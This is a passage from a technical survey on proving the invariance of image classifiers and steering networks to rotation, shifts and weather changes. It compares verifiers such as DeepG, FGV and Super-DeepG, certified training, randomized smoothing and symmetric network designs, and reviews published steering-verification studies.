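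Yang and colleagues report that FGV is up to 42,600 times faster than DeepG. That figure comes from MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, where FGV took 0.00045 seconds per image and DeepG took 19.12 seconds. But FGV ran on a GPU, which DeepG doesn't support, and the two tools checked different networks. FGV's networks were specially trained to keep interval bounds narrow.

### Super-DeepG: the same lines from closed formulas

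Super-DeepG, a tool by Cohen and colleagues, combines DeepG's lines with FGV's use of a GPU. It keeps the three steps but removes the linear program and the step-by-step search, which are hard to run in parallel.

For the first step, they prove that the best lower line must touch at least one sample. If it touched none, DeepG could raise it slightly and reduce the average gap. Super-DeepG therefore considers every sample in turn and computes the best line through it. A line through the sample at angle θₚ stays below the others only if its slope is

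- at most the smallest slope from that sample to any sample on its right, and
- at least the largest slope from any sample on its left.

The average gap is smallest at the upper of these two limits on the slope if θₚ lies to the left of the average angle, and at the lower limit if θₚ lies to the right.

The five samples from DeepG's example confirm this. The slopes from the first sample to the other four are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9, so the line's slope can be at most −0.9. The line with this slope through 0.98 at 0.1 radians is 1.07 − 0.90φ, the same line DeepG found by linear programming. Cohen and colleagues' printed formula appears to swap the two cases, since for the first sample it would require a slope from samples on its left, and there are none. Even if their program contained the same mistake, its proofs would remain sound, because the third step corrects any line.

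The second step uses a GPU program by Batten and colleagues to calculate K. For the third step, Super-DeepG cuts the range into N equal parts and checks all their midpoints at once, instead of deciding after each check where to look next. To keep the error within a tolerance ε, it needs

N ≥ K · (width of the range)/(2ε).

For an MNIST range of 1 degree (0.0175 radians), with K = 29 and ε = 0.001, about 250 parts are enough. This approach evaluates many points that DeepG would skip, but a GPU can process them together.

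The results below also show the clean accuracy, which is the share of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly and the upper limit on any certified share.

| Images and change | Clean accuracy | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
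| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel in both directions | 99% | 98% | 98% | 460.93 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, shear ±2% | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278.29 | 0.71 |
| TinyImageNet, rotation ±5° | 59% | – | 18% | – | 3.73 |

Cohen and colleagues say that DeepG does not scale to TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For MNIST rotations, Super-DeepG proved invariance for as many digits as the network classified correctly, so a better verifier could not have proved more. On TinyImageNet, it proved invariance for fewer than a third of the correctly classified photographs. The rest of the correctly classified photographs make up 41 per cent of the test images. The network may misclassify these at some angles, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it doesn't. A search for failing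 angles would help to separate these explanations, but Cohen and colleagues do not report one.

Each share in the table comes from only the first 100 test images. For a result of 65 out of 100, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, so small differences between rows could be due to chance. The comparison between DeepG and Super-DeepG is more reliable because both checked the same images.

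The speed-up is less certain than the certified shares. Super-DeepG ran on a GPU and DeepG on an ordinary processor, so the 526-fold speed-up on MNIST reflects different hardware as well as better formulas. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, Yang and colleagues report the same 65 per cent with DeepG, but in 78.18 seconds per image, compared with 2,389.70 for Cohen and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues attribute their slower times to a weaker processor and to running DeepG inside a software container. These two causes probably don't account for the whole 31-fold difference, because in another setting, on MNIST, where both groups report 86 per cent, their times differ by a factor of only 2.5. Measured against Yang's time, Super-DeepG would be about 10 times faster than DeepG on CIFAR-10, rather than 315 times.

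### Why narrower pieces help so much

The MNIST result depends on the width of the pieces. Super-DeepG verified 86 per cent of the digits with pieces of 6 degrees and 98 per cent with pieces of 1 degree. Cohen and colleagues also increased the number of checkpoints inside each piece from 250 to 25,000, but this made little difference.

A smooth curve is almost straight over a short range. Where the pixel ½ sin 2θ curves most, the largest gap between the curve and a straight line joining its ends is about w²/4 for a piece of width w. This gap falls from 0.0027 for 6 degrees to 0.00008 for 1 degree, which is 36 times smaller. The height of an interval around a rising or falling pixel shrinks only in proportion to w, so the same change makes it 6 times smaller. Using narrower pieces therefore tightens linear bounds more than interval bounds.

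The other reason is the kinks in a pixel's value, which occur where its source crosses a grid line. A corner pixel of an MNIST image is about 19 pixels from the centre, so its source moves about 2 pixels during a turn of 6 degrees. The source can cross a thin pen stroke on the way, which takes the pixel from black to white and back to black. During a turn of 1 degree, the source moves a third of a pixel and crosses few or no grid lines.

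Double lines at 6 degrees verified 91 per cent of the digits, taking 28.3 seconds per image. Super-DeepG's single lines at 1 degree verified 98 per cent, taking 0.40 seconds per image. The two tools ran on different hardware, but when the verifier is fast and there is only one parameter, splitting the range works better than using closer-fitting lines.

### Why FGV stalls at 23 per cent

FGV's simple boxes do well on networks trained for FGV. Cohen and colleagues found that for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, FGV certified 63.2 per cent of images in 1.04 seconds each, splitting the range into pieces of 0.0002 degrees. Super-DeepG certified 63.1 per cent in 0.97 seconds each, with pieces about 60 times wider. On MNIST, FGV certified the same share of images as Super-DeepG about 85 times faster.

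The picture changes for the CIFAR-10 network in the table, which had no such training:

| Tool | Width of each piece | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 6% | 0.57 |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 19% | 5.39 |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.40 |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 23% | 443 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.90 |

Super-DeepG is faster here than in the first table because it used 10 samples instead of 1,000, with no loss of certified images.

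FGV needs such narrow pieces because the intervals are loose. Interval propagation widens them from layer to layer, and training for certification limits this widening. Without that training, tiny intervals around the pixels can become wide intervals around the class scores, as in the example with weights of 1,000.

But loose intervals cannot explain a limit of 23 per cent that remains however small the pieces get. As the pieces shrink, each box shrinks towards a single image, for which interval propagation is exact. Super-DeepG proved that 65 per cent of the images keep their label with a positive margin, so with small enough pieces and exact arithmetic, FGV would prove at least those 65 per cent too.

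Rounding is one possible cause of the plateau. FGV builds on the PyTorch software library, which normally stores numbers with 32 bits. In a piece of 0.000002 degrees, the source of a corner pixel moves less than a millionth of a pixel. This is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near the pixel's coordinates, so finer splitting cannot give sharper limits. However, the pieces of 0.00002 degrees are ten times wider and already gave 23 per cent, so rounding may not be the full explanation. The two programs may also have prepared the images differently. Cohen and colleagues describe the plateau but do not investigate its cause.

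Other results also suggest that the lack of geometric training is only part of the explanation. On the TinyImageNet network, which also had no geometric training, FGV certified 47 per cent of images under shearing and 35 per cent under scaling, while Super-DeepG certified 48 and 36 per cent. Under rotation, FGV reached 10 per cent and then ran out of memory.

### More parameters

All of these methods become slower when several parameters vary together. Super-DeepG encloses each pixel's value between two lines when one parameter varies, two planes when two vary, and two hyperplanes when more vary. With d parameters, each candidate line, plane or hyperplane must touch d + 1 samples. Ten samples therefore give 45 candidates with one parameter, 120 with two and 252 with four, which is still manageable.

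The work in the correction step grows much faster with the number of parameters d, because splitting each parameter's range into N parts makes N^d cells. With N = 250, there are 62,500 cells for two parameters and about 3.9 billion for four, and Super-DeepG has to evaluate every pixel in each cell. The range itself must also be split into more pieces. For the MNIST shifts, pieces of 0.2 pixels in each direction make 100 squares. Cohen and colleagues report results for at most two parameters.

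DeepG's adaptive search can skip cells that cannot contain the largest error, so this growth affects it less, and Balunović and colleagues applied it to combinations of more transformations. Yang and colleagues report that DeepG certified 86 per cent of MNIST digits under rotations of up to 30 degrees, but only 34 per cent when scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness varied together, even with rotation limited to 5 degrees. The two tests used different networks, so the extra parameters may not account for the whole drop.

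Some parameters add much less work than others. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, so a verifier can include it exactly in the linear bounds as long as no pixel reaches black or white. Contrast multiplies the interpolated value, which depends on the angle, so its effect is not linear when the image also rotates. For a camera that tilts in changing light, a tool could therefore split only the angle and contrast ranges and keep the brightness range whole.

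## Can a network be built or trained so that its invariance is provable?

How much a verifier can prove depends on the network as well as on the pixel bounds. FGV certified 63 per cent of CIFAR-10 images on a network trained for verification, but only 23 per cent on a network without that training. Designers can make proofs easier by training the network on the verifier's own bounds, by having the network vote over many randomly changed copies of each image, or by choosing a structure that is invariant whatever its weights.

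### Training on worst-case bounds

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Yang and colleagues add a second loss for the worst scores that FGV's bounds allow. Their method, Certified Geometric Training (CGT), handles a rotation like this:

1. It picks a random angle θ from the full range and takes the small interval from θ − ν to θ + ν.
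2. FGV bounds every pixel over this interval and propagates the bounds to the class scores.
3. CGT combines the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limits for all other classes into one list of worst-case scores.
4. The total loss is κ · (loss on the image rotated by θ) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores).

Suppose the correct class scores 3 ± 1 and its only rival scores 2 ± 1. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for two classes, where the margin m is the correct class's score minus the rival's. The ordinary margin is 1, giving a loss of 0.31. In the worst case the correct class scores 2 and the rival 3, so the margin is −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training narrows both intervals to ± 0.25 without changing the ordinary scores, the worst-case margin rises to 0.5 and the worst-case loss falls to 0.47. Training to reduce the worst-case loss therefore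 moves the weights towards values that keep the bounds narrow.

Training starts with κ = 1 and ν = 0, so the network first learns the task. CGT then lowers κ to 0.5 and widens the interval. Because every batch gets a new random angle, training gradually covers the whole range without bounding every piece at every step. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training images takes 6.1 seconds, compared with 5.1 seconds for ordinary training on rotated images. For a steering network, CGT treats both ends of the output interval as predictions and averages their squared errors.

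Yang and colleagues report these results on the full test sets of 10,000 images:

| Images and changes | Clean accuracy | Certified share |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, shift ±2 pixels in both directions | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 70.1% | 51.0% |
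| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 71.3% | 42.3% |
| TinyImageNet, shear ±2% | 27.3% | 18.7% |
| TinyImageNet, scaling ±2% | 26.1% | 15.2% |
| TinyImageNet, rotation ±5° | 26.0% | 13.1% |

The gain is largest for the combination of four changes on MNIST, where DeepG had certified 34 per cent of digits on a network without this training. For rotation with shear on CIFAR-10, widening the training interval raised the certified share from 45.6 to 51.7 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 73.5 to 69.8 per cent. Widening it further lowered both.

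Yang and colleagues also compared training methods on CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, using FGV as the verifier each time:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified share |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated images only | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| Rotated images with adversarial pixel noise | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Interval bounds over a norm ball around rotated images | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| CGT | 80.5% | 63.2% |

The 0.04 per cent may reflect FGV's loose bounds more than real failures. Yang and colleagues conclude that training for certification works better than using a more precise verifier. That was reasonable in 2022, when precise verifiers were slow, but Super-DeepG's results have weakened the case for it. Super-DeepG certified 65 per cent of the first 100 CIFAR-10 images on a network trained without interval methods, the same share as CGT with FGV. CGT's remaining advantage in that comparison is its higher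 clean accuracy.

On TinyImageNet the conclusion is reversed. When Cohen and colleagues tested the CGT networks, they measured clean accuracies of 26.0 to 27.3 per cent, while a network without geometric training classified 59 per cent of 100 images correctly. They also ran Super-DeepG on both:

| Change | Certified with CGT | Certified without geometric training |
|---|---|---|
| Shear ±2% | 19.4% | 48% |
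| Scaling ±2% | 15.9% | 36% |
| Rotation ±5° | 13.0% | 18% |

The last column covers only 100 images, so the gap for rotation could be due to chance, but the other two gaps are too large for that. The comparison does not isolate the effect of CGT, because the networks also differ in other ways. But it shows that a network can gain more certified images from better accuracy than it loses from being harder to verify. Even Yang's larger TinyImageNet network, with 32 to 36 per cent clean accuracy, has a smaller share of images certified for shear and scaling than the network without geometric training.

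Interval training probably lowers accuracy because intervals do not account for the cancellation when a filter subtracts neighbouring pixels. Penalising wide bounds therefore discourages the contrasts a network needs to tell 200 similar classes apart.

### Voting over random changes

Randomised smoothing does not need bounds on the network's layers. It builds a new classifier g from an ordinary classifier f. To classify an image, g changes it by a random amount β, many times over, and returns the label that f gives most often:

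g(x) = the label k for which the probability of f(T(x; β)) = k is highest.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, draw β from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Their basic proof requires changes that add up:

T(T(x; γ); β) = T(x; γ + β).

Brightness changes meet this condition as long as no pixel reaches black or white, because adding 0.05 and then 0.10 is the same as adding 0.15.

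Let A be the set of brightness changes at which f answers "stop sign". On the original image, the share of votes for "stop sign" is the probability that β falls in A, and suppose this is at least p. If the image has already been brightened by γ, the total change is γ + β, which follows the same bell curve centred on γ instead of 0. As the curve moves right, it loses the largest fraction of its height at the points furthest left. The worst case for the vote is therefore a set A that consists of everything to the left of some point.

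Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. For A to have probability p before the shift, its right-hand end must be at σΦ⁻¹(p). After the shift, the vote for "stop sign" is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − γ/σ).

No rival can win while this exceeds one half, so g keeps its label for every brightness change with

|γ| < σΦ⁻¹(p).

If the runner-up class is known to have a share of at most q, the same argument gives the slightly more general limit that Fischer and colleagues use, (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

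A program can only estimate p from samples. Suppose σ = 0.1 and f outputs "stop sign" for 950 of 1,000 random brightness changes. We can then be 99 per cent confident that p is at least 0.93. If it is, g's label stays the same for every brightness change of up to 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.93), or about 0.148. After a change of 0.1, for instance, the probability that f outputs "stop sign" under the random changes is still at least Φ(0.48), or 68 per cent.

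The certificate applies to the vote g, not to the network f. In this example, f gives a different answer for 50 of the brightness changes, so it is not invariant. A car would have to run the whole vote on every frame to benefit from the guarantee. Yang and colleagues object that this can take up to 10,000 runs of the network per image.

They also call smoothing unsound, because an unlucky sample can lead it to certify an image for which the property is false. A 99 per cent confidence level allows this for up to 1 per cent of images, or 1,080 of the 108,000 frames in an hour of driving at 30 frames per second. However, raising the confidence level reduces the certified range only slightly. If all 1,000 samples agree, the range is 2.6σ at 99 per cent confidence and 2.2σ when the allowed chance of error is one in a million.

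Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, call a change resolvable if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once with some other parameter. Brightness, contrast and Gaussian blur are all resolvable. For blur, the parameter is the variance of the blurring curve, and blurring twice adds the two variances. A variance cannot be negative, so a normal distribution is a poor fit, and Li and colleagues found that an exponential distribution works better. With an exponential distribution of mean m, the same argument gives a certified range of m · ln(1/(2 − 2p)), which is about twice the mean when p = 0.93.

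### What interpolation does to the proof

Rotating an image twice with interpolation does not give the same result as rotating it once by the total angle, because each interpolation blurs the image a little. Half-pixel shifts have the same problem and are easier to calculate. Take the row of pixels 0, 1, 0, 0. Shifting it right by half a pixel gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and shifting it again gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single shift by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 1, 0. The two results differ by 0.61 in Euclidean distance, and f might label them differently, so we can no longer replace γ followed by β with the single change γ + β.

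Fischer and colleagues repair the proof in three steps:

1. They find a limit E on the Euclidean distance between the image rotated twice and the image rotated once by the total angle.
2. They make f robust to any pixel change of size E, using a second vote over random pixel noise.
3. The extra blur can then no longer affect f's label, so the original argument applies. If E holds only with probability 1 − ρ, they subtract ρ from p and add it to q.

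For MNIST, E is 0.45 and the pixel noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. The inner vote has to reach Φ(0.45/0.25), or about 96 per cent, by the same formula as before. The two votes use 200 rotations with 10,000 noisy copies of each, so each digit takes two million runs of the network and 22 seconds.

The following shares have 99 per cent confidence per certificate. "Restricted ImageNet" is a version of ImageNet with 10 classes.

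| Images | Accuracy of f | g correct, unrotated | Certified for ±10° | Certified for ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 89% | 88% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56% | 32% | 30% | 25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 78% | 64% | 62% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 38% | 16% | 12% | 6% |

These guarantees also depend on E, which Fischer and colleagues estimated from a collection of images and which holds for about 99 per cent of images of the same kind. For the last two rows, they tried ten random angles instead of bounding the error over all angles, because the full calculation took too long. They acknowledge that these certificates formally hold only against randomly chosen rotations.

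Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the pixel noise. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same paper is 91 per cent accurate, but the one trained to withstand noise and rotation is only 56 per cent accurate. Smoothing without the second vote gives no proof, but it still helps in practice. Fischer and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 images by the worst of 100 random angles within 30 degrees. The ordinary network classified 26 per cent of the rotated images correctly, compared with 85 per cent for its smoothed version. However, they apparently used the ordinary network to choose the angles, so a search aimed at the smoothed version might find more failures.

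To handle interpolation, Li and colleagues instead sample many angles across the range and calculate an upper limit on how far any image in between can be from a sampled one. A vote over copies of each sampled image with added pixel noise must then certify a norm ball around that image large enough to cover this distance. The distance limit is proven, so only the vote is statistical. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, they certified 30.4 per cent of ImageNet images. Wang and colleagues list 63.6 per cent for this method on CIFAR-10 over the same range, against 22 per cent for Fischer's. They put the running time of Li's method at 20 minutes per ImageNet image.

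Some image changes have no convenient formula for combining them. *GSmooth* (2022) addresses these changes and criticises earlier smoothing methods for covering only simple ones, such as shifts and rotations. According to Wang and colleagues, it trains a small network to imitate the image change and applies smoothing to the imitation. The certificate therefore depends on how accurate the imitation is. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, GSmooth certified 65.6 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent for Li's method.

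### When the original image is unknown

Most proofs about image changes start from a known image x and cover its rotated versions. A car whose camera has tilted has only the rotated image x′, and it would be useful to know whether the network would have given the same answer for the upright x. If the change is pixel noise of limited size, a proof can start from x′ instead, because x is as close to x′ as x′ is to x. A proof that covers the rotated versions of x′ may still miss x, because rotating x′ back does not restore the pixels that interpolation has blurred.

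Fischer and colleagues bound the interpolation error without seeing x by computing limits on every original image that could have produced x′. In one example, they know only that the angle was between 23 and 26 degrees, and they use the rotated picture to narrow one pixel of the original to between 0.73 and 1. This calculation has to run while the system is in use and can be slow, so they also tried the limit E from their image collection. With E, they certified that 91 of 100 deliberately rotated MNIST digits had the same label as their unseen originals, and the label was correct.

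### Smoothing a steering value

Fischer and Li apply smoothing to classifiers, whose predicted labels can be counted as votes. A steering network outputs a number, so its smoothed version needs an average or a median instead.

The average gives a weak guarantee. If outputs can lie anywhere in a range of width W, shifting the bell curve by γ can change the average by up to W · (2Φ(γ/2σ) − 1). For front wheels that turn 25 degrees either way, a roll of 2 degrees and σ = 10 degrees, the limit is 50 · 0.08, or 4 degrees at the wheels. That is nearly five times the tolerance of 0.84 degrees that Ghalan and colleagues derived from lane width. Reducing the limit to 0.84 degrees would take a σ of about 47 degrees, and few pictures rolled that far are useful for steering.

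The median does better because it uses the outputs that actually occur. By the same argument as for the vote, the median after a roll of γ must lie between the Φ(−γ/σ) and Φ(γ/σ) quantiles of the outputs before the roll. For γ = 2 and σ = 10 degrees, these are the 42nd and 58th percentiles. If both are within t of the original median, the smoothed network is t-safe for rolls of up to 2 degrees. Sampling error and interpolation need the same corrections as before.

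### Invariance by construction

Some invariance properties hold for any choice of weights, so nobody has to verify them image by image. Let R turn a square image by 90 degrees and define

F(x) = ¼ · [f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)].

Replacing x with Rx gives the same four terms in a different order, because four quarter turns restore the original image. F is therefore invariant to quarter turns for every image, apart from rounding errors.

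A quarter turn is exact because it moves the pixel at (i, j) to (−j, i), which is another pixel position. No interpolation is needed and no pixel leaves the square. Any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees moves some pixels to points between grid positions. For example, a turn of about 36.87 degrees takes (5, 0) exactly to (4, 3) but takes (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6).

Averaging f over twelve rotations spaced 30 degrees apart therefore gives only approximate invariance. If f changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, a rotation by 30 degrees changes the average by at most L · E, where E is again the interpolation error. This bound does not cover rotations by angles between these steps, such as 15 degrees.

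Image borders cause another error. Rotating a picture brings in areas that the original did not show, and software often fills them with black. Yang's driving network takes images of 66 by 200 pixels. A roll of 2 degrees adds black wedges up to 3.5 pixels high, which cover about 3 per cent of the picture. Fischer and colleagues avoid this for square images by blacking out everything outside a central circle, which covers the same region after any rotation. In Yang's images, the largest such circle covers only 26 per cent of the area, so a steering network would lose most of the road.

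Group convolutions build the symmetry into the layers. An ordinary convolution applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the image by a whole pixel shifts the result by a pixel, except at the borders. A group convolution for quarter turns also applies each filter in four orientations. Turning the image then turns the four result maps and changes their order. If the last layer averages over all positions and orientations, the output stays the same. The network needs no extra weights for the turned filters, but it computes four times as many maps.

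This symmetry is easily lost when a layer skips positions. The first layer of Yang's driving network moves a filter 5 pixels wide across the 200 columns in steps of 2, so it never reaches the last column. When the image is mirrored, the filter misses what used to be the first column instead, and all its positions shift by one pixel relative to the picture's content. Mirrored filters would therefore not make this network exactly equivariant to mirroring.

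Combining two complete runs avoids the problem. If M mirrors the image,

F(x) = ½ · [f(x) − f(Mx)]

satisfies F(Mx) = −F(x) for every image and every f. On computers that round to the nearest number, it holds without rounding error, because a − b and b − a are exact opposites. This is useful for a steering network on marked lanes, though on a two-way road it would impose the wrong rule.

A network can also rotate each image to a standard (canonical) orientation before classifying it. For a road image, this could mean estimating the tilt of the horizon and rotating the image until the horizon is level. The method would be exactly invariant if tilting the image by c always raised the estimate by c and rotating it back restored the original pixels. The second condition fails because rotation requires interpolating between pixels. The estimate can also jump when two orientations fit almost equally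 well, so a tiny change in the original image may greatly change the image the network receives.

Exact symmetries can still reduce how much a verifier has to check. Rotating a square image by c + 90 degrees gives the same pixels as rotating it by c degrees and then by 90. So if a classifier is invariant to quarter turns, a proof for angles from −45 to 45 degrees covers the full circle. For a steering network that uses the mirrored formula, a proof of t-safety for one frame under rolls of up to 2 degrees either way also covers that frame's mirror image.

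### Does robustness to noise compete with invariance?

A network that always gives the same answer meets both requirements, but they can conflict once the network must also be correct. Suppose a 1 rotated by 20 degrees is within a distance of 3 of a 7. No classifier can then label both digits correctly while keeping the 1's label for rotations up to 20 degrees and the 7's label within a radius of 3.

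Training with pixel noise has had mixed effects on robustness to rotation and other geometric changes. Rowe and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network against pixel noise made it worse under rotations and shifts. Wang and colleagues attacked two versions of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with combined rotation, shift and scaling. The ordinary version kept 28.2 per cent accuracy and the noise-trained version 30.6 per cent, which they do not consider a significant improvement. In Yang's comparison of training methods, adding pixel noise to rotated training images raised the share that FGV could certify from almost nothing to 38.8 per cent. Part of that increase may come from tighter bounds rather than fewer failures.

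In smoothing with interpolation, the inner vote must withstand pixel changes before the outer vote can certify rotations. Fischer and colleagues measured the resulting trade-off on ImageNet. Raising the error limit E from 0.95 to 1.35 increased the share of images for which the limit holds from 75 to 99 per cent, but halved the share certified for rotations of up to 30 degrees, from 12 to 6 per cent.

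## What has been proved about steering networks?

Far fewer proofs exist for steering networks than for classifiers. In 2017 Pei and colleagues used VeriVis to find many violations in four steering networks, but they did not report how many images passed. Later studies tried to bound how far the steering can move under pixel changes, camera roll, fog and darkness.

### SDLV: when does a changed angle count as wrong?

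DLV, the search tool of Huang and colleagues, looks for a change of label, but a steering network outputs an angle rather than a label. Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe two ways around this in *Verification of Steering Angle Safety for Self-Driving Cars Using Convex Optimization*. Their earlier tool, SDLV (2021), accepted the steering for a changed image only if the image activated the same share of the network's units as the original and the new angle satisfied two limits on how far it may move, similar to the test in DeepTest. The share of active units is a poor predictor of where the car will go, and Wu and colleagues later called this criterion too crude for avoiding collisions.

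Their newer method, published online in January 2023, uses a program that plans emergency manoeuvres to compute a critical steering angle that still avoids the surrounding traffic. Any angle between this critical angle and the network's original output counts as safe.

The original output is therefore one end of the safe interval, and any move away from the critical angle, however small, counts as unsafe. The method reports a counterexample in one printed example, where the steering changes from −13.12 to −13.06 degrees, but none in another, where it changes from −17.38 to −14.32 degrees. The critical angle also depends on the positions and speeds of other cars, which a single photograph does not show. Wu and colleagues assumed these values for the two scenes they describe in detail.

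Wu and colleagues tested a network with DAVE-2's layout and more than a million parameters on 100 randomly chosen road images of 135 by 240 pixels. The search raised or lowered individual values in the network's first layer by one unit and then worked back to an image, rather than rotating or darkening the images. When it could change up to 300 of the layer's 1,824 values, it found counterexamples for 98 images, compared with 73 for SDLV. They take this as a sign that the new criterion is more precise, but a criterion that rejects a change of 0.06 degrees will reject more images whether or not it is a good one.

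For the other two images, the search reached its limit without finding a counterexample. This does not prove that the whole region contains none, because most of the 1,824 values never changed during the search. The result also provides no evidence about rotation or lighting.

### Steering under rolls of two degrees

Yang and colleagues proved bounds on the output of three networks with DAVE-2's layout when Udacity road images are rotated by up to 2 degrees either way, using bilinear interpolation. Their verifier, FGV, divided the 4-degree range into 4,000 pieces and took about 0.11 seconds per image.

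All three networks trained on rotated images. The second also used dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, and the third used CGT, which penalises wide bounds. Yang and colleagues did not fix a tolerance t. They measured the width of the steering range that FGV could prove for each image, and averaged it over a test set whose size they do not state:

| Training | Mean steering error | Mean proven worst-case error | Mean width of proven range |
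|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated images | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Rotated images and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

A proven range of 180 degrees contains every angle from hard left to hard right, so the first two networks have no useful guarantee. They may still steer steadily in practice, because interval bounds are very loose on networks that were not trained with them. A search for bad angles would have helped show whether they do, but Yang and colleagues do not report one.

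For the CGT network, the range for each image includes the steering for the unrotated image. An image with the average width is therefore t-safe for t = 5.43 degrees, slightly less than the 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) that Pei and colleagues probably allowed at the steering wheel. If Yang's angles also refer to the steering wheel, 5.43 degrees is within the lane-width tolerance at 20 miles per hour. But this figure is based on an average, and without the width for each image we can't say what share of images meets any particular tolerance.

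A network can have a low proven worst-case error without steering well. This error is the distance from the correct angle to the farther end of the proven range. When the range runs from −90 to 90 degrees and the correct angle is y, the error is 90 + |y|. The error in the first row is 97.56 degrees, so the correct angles averaged about 7.6 degrees in size. A network that always steered straight ahead would therefore have a worst-case error of about 7.6 degrees, lower than the CGT network's 8.05 degrees, and a proven range of width zero.

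CGT still combines a mean error of 5.36 degrees on ordinary images with a narrow proven range, which always driving straight does not. Ordinary steering error makes up most of its 8.05-degree guarantee, and the rotation adds about 2.7 degrees, half the width of the range. Reducing the steering error would therefore improve this guarantee more than tightening the bounds would.

### Attempts that produced no proof

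Even a small network can be hard to verify. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 234,136 parameters to find the centre of a Lego track for a small robot car. They wanted to prove that its output changes little when every pixel varies by up to ε. These changes form a norm ball rather than a transformation family.

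Four verifiers were run through a common interface. Two did not support the network's operations, one stopped with an error and one returned "unknown". α,β-CROWN would have needed modification to handle a network that is not a classifier. An earlier version of the Vanderbilt verifier gave bounds for one image 112 pixels wide. With ε = 0.001 (about a quarter of one grey level if pixels run from 0 to 1), the bounds on the track's centre ran from column 9 to column 107. With ε = 0.01, they covered the entire image.

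Bukhari and colleagues also trained a second network with the robustness requirement as part of its loss, but its bounds were no tighter. They attribute part of the difficulty to max pooling and to the curved activation function (tanh) in the last layer, neither of which is used in the driving networks of Yang and colleagues.

Some studies accept a statistical guarantee instead. In *Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues (2025) give probabilistic guarantees for image changes too small for a person to notice. Ghalan and colleagues point out that these guarantees don't cover large changes such as nightfall. In *QUANTIVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues analyse a complete driving system in a given traffic scenario. They build a simpler model of the system's behaviour and prove safety properties of that model. Those properties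 then hold for the real system with a stated probability.

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) concerns an Audi network that outputs the next point for the car to drive to and the direction it should face. The method trains an extra component, attached near the network's output, to recognise a chosen property of the road scene. Any guarantee depends on how reliably this component recognises the property, which need not be invariance.

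### Four small networks and two simulated roads

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher published the most detailed study of steering under changing weather and light in September 2026. They drove a simulated car in CARLA on a highway loop, in both directions, and on an urban arterial road with tighter bends and a lap of 1.42 miles. An expert program steered through the urban road's two intersections, which they excluded from the measurements.

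Each road had two networks, a clear-trained one that learned only from clear weather and a mixed-trained one that also learned from fog, night and low sun. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The arterial networks are larger, with 50,944 and 101,888, because they needed larger images to drive well.

Each network learned by imitating a larger one with about 107,000 ReLUs, which Ghalan and colleagues did not try to verify. The networks also drove during training, and when one strayed, an expert program supplied the correct steering for the new position. Ghalan and colleagues made the networks wider rather than deeper to keep the bounds tight. With the same number of ReLUs, extra depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

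At each position along the road (a pose), the simulator produced one image in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or with low sun. The transformation family consists of all blends of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_disturbed − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The parameter s sets the strength of the weather disturbance, from 0 (clear) to 1 (full strength). Each pixel's value changes linearly with s, so the verifier can represent these images exactly, without the sampling and correction that rotation requires.

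Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog. Its pictures resembled the simulator's fog fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to them than to the simulator's. They also considered real photographs of the same places in good and bad weather, but these came from separate drives, so the camera position differed too. They left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random.

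### From single frames to a whole lap

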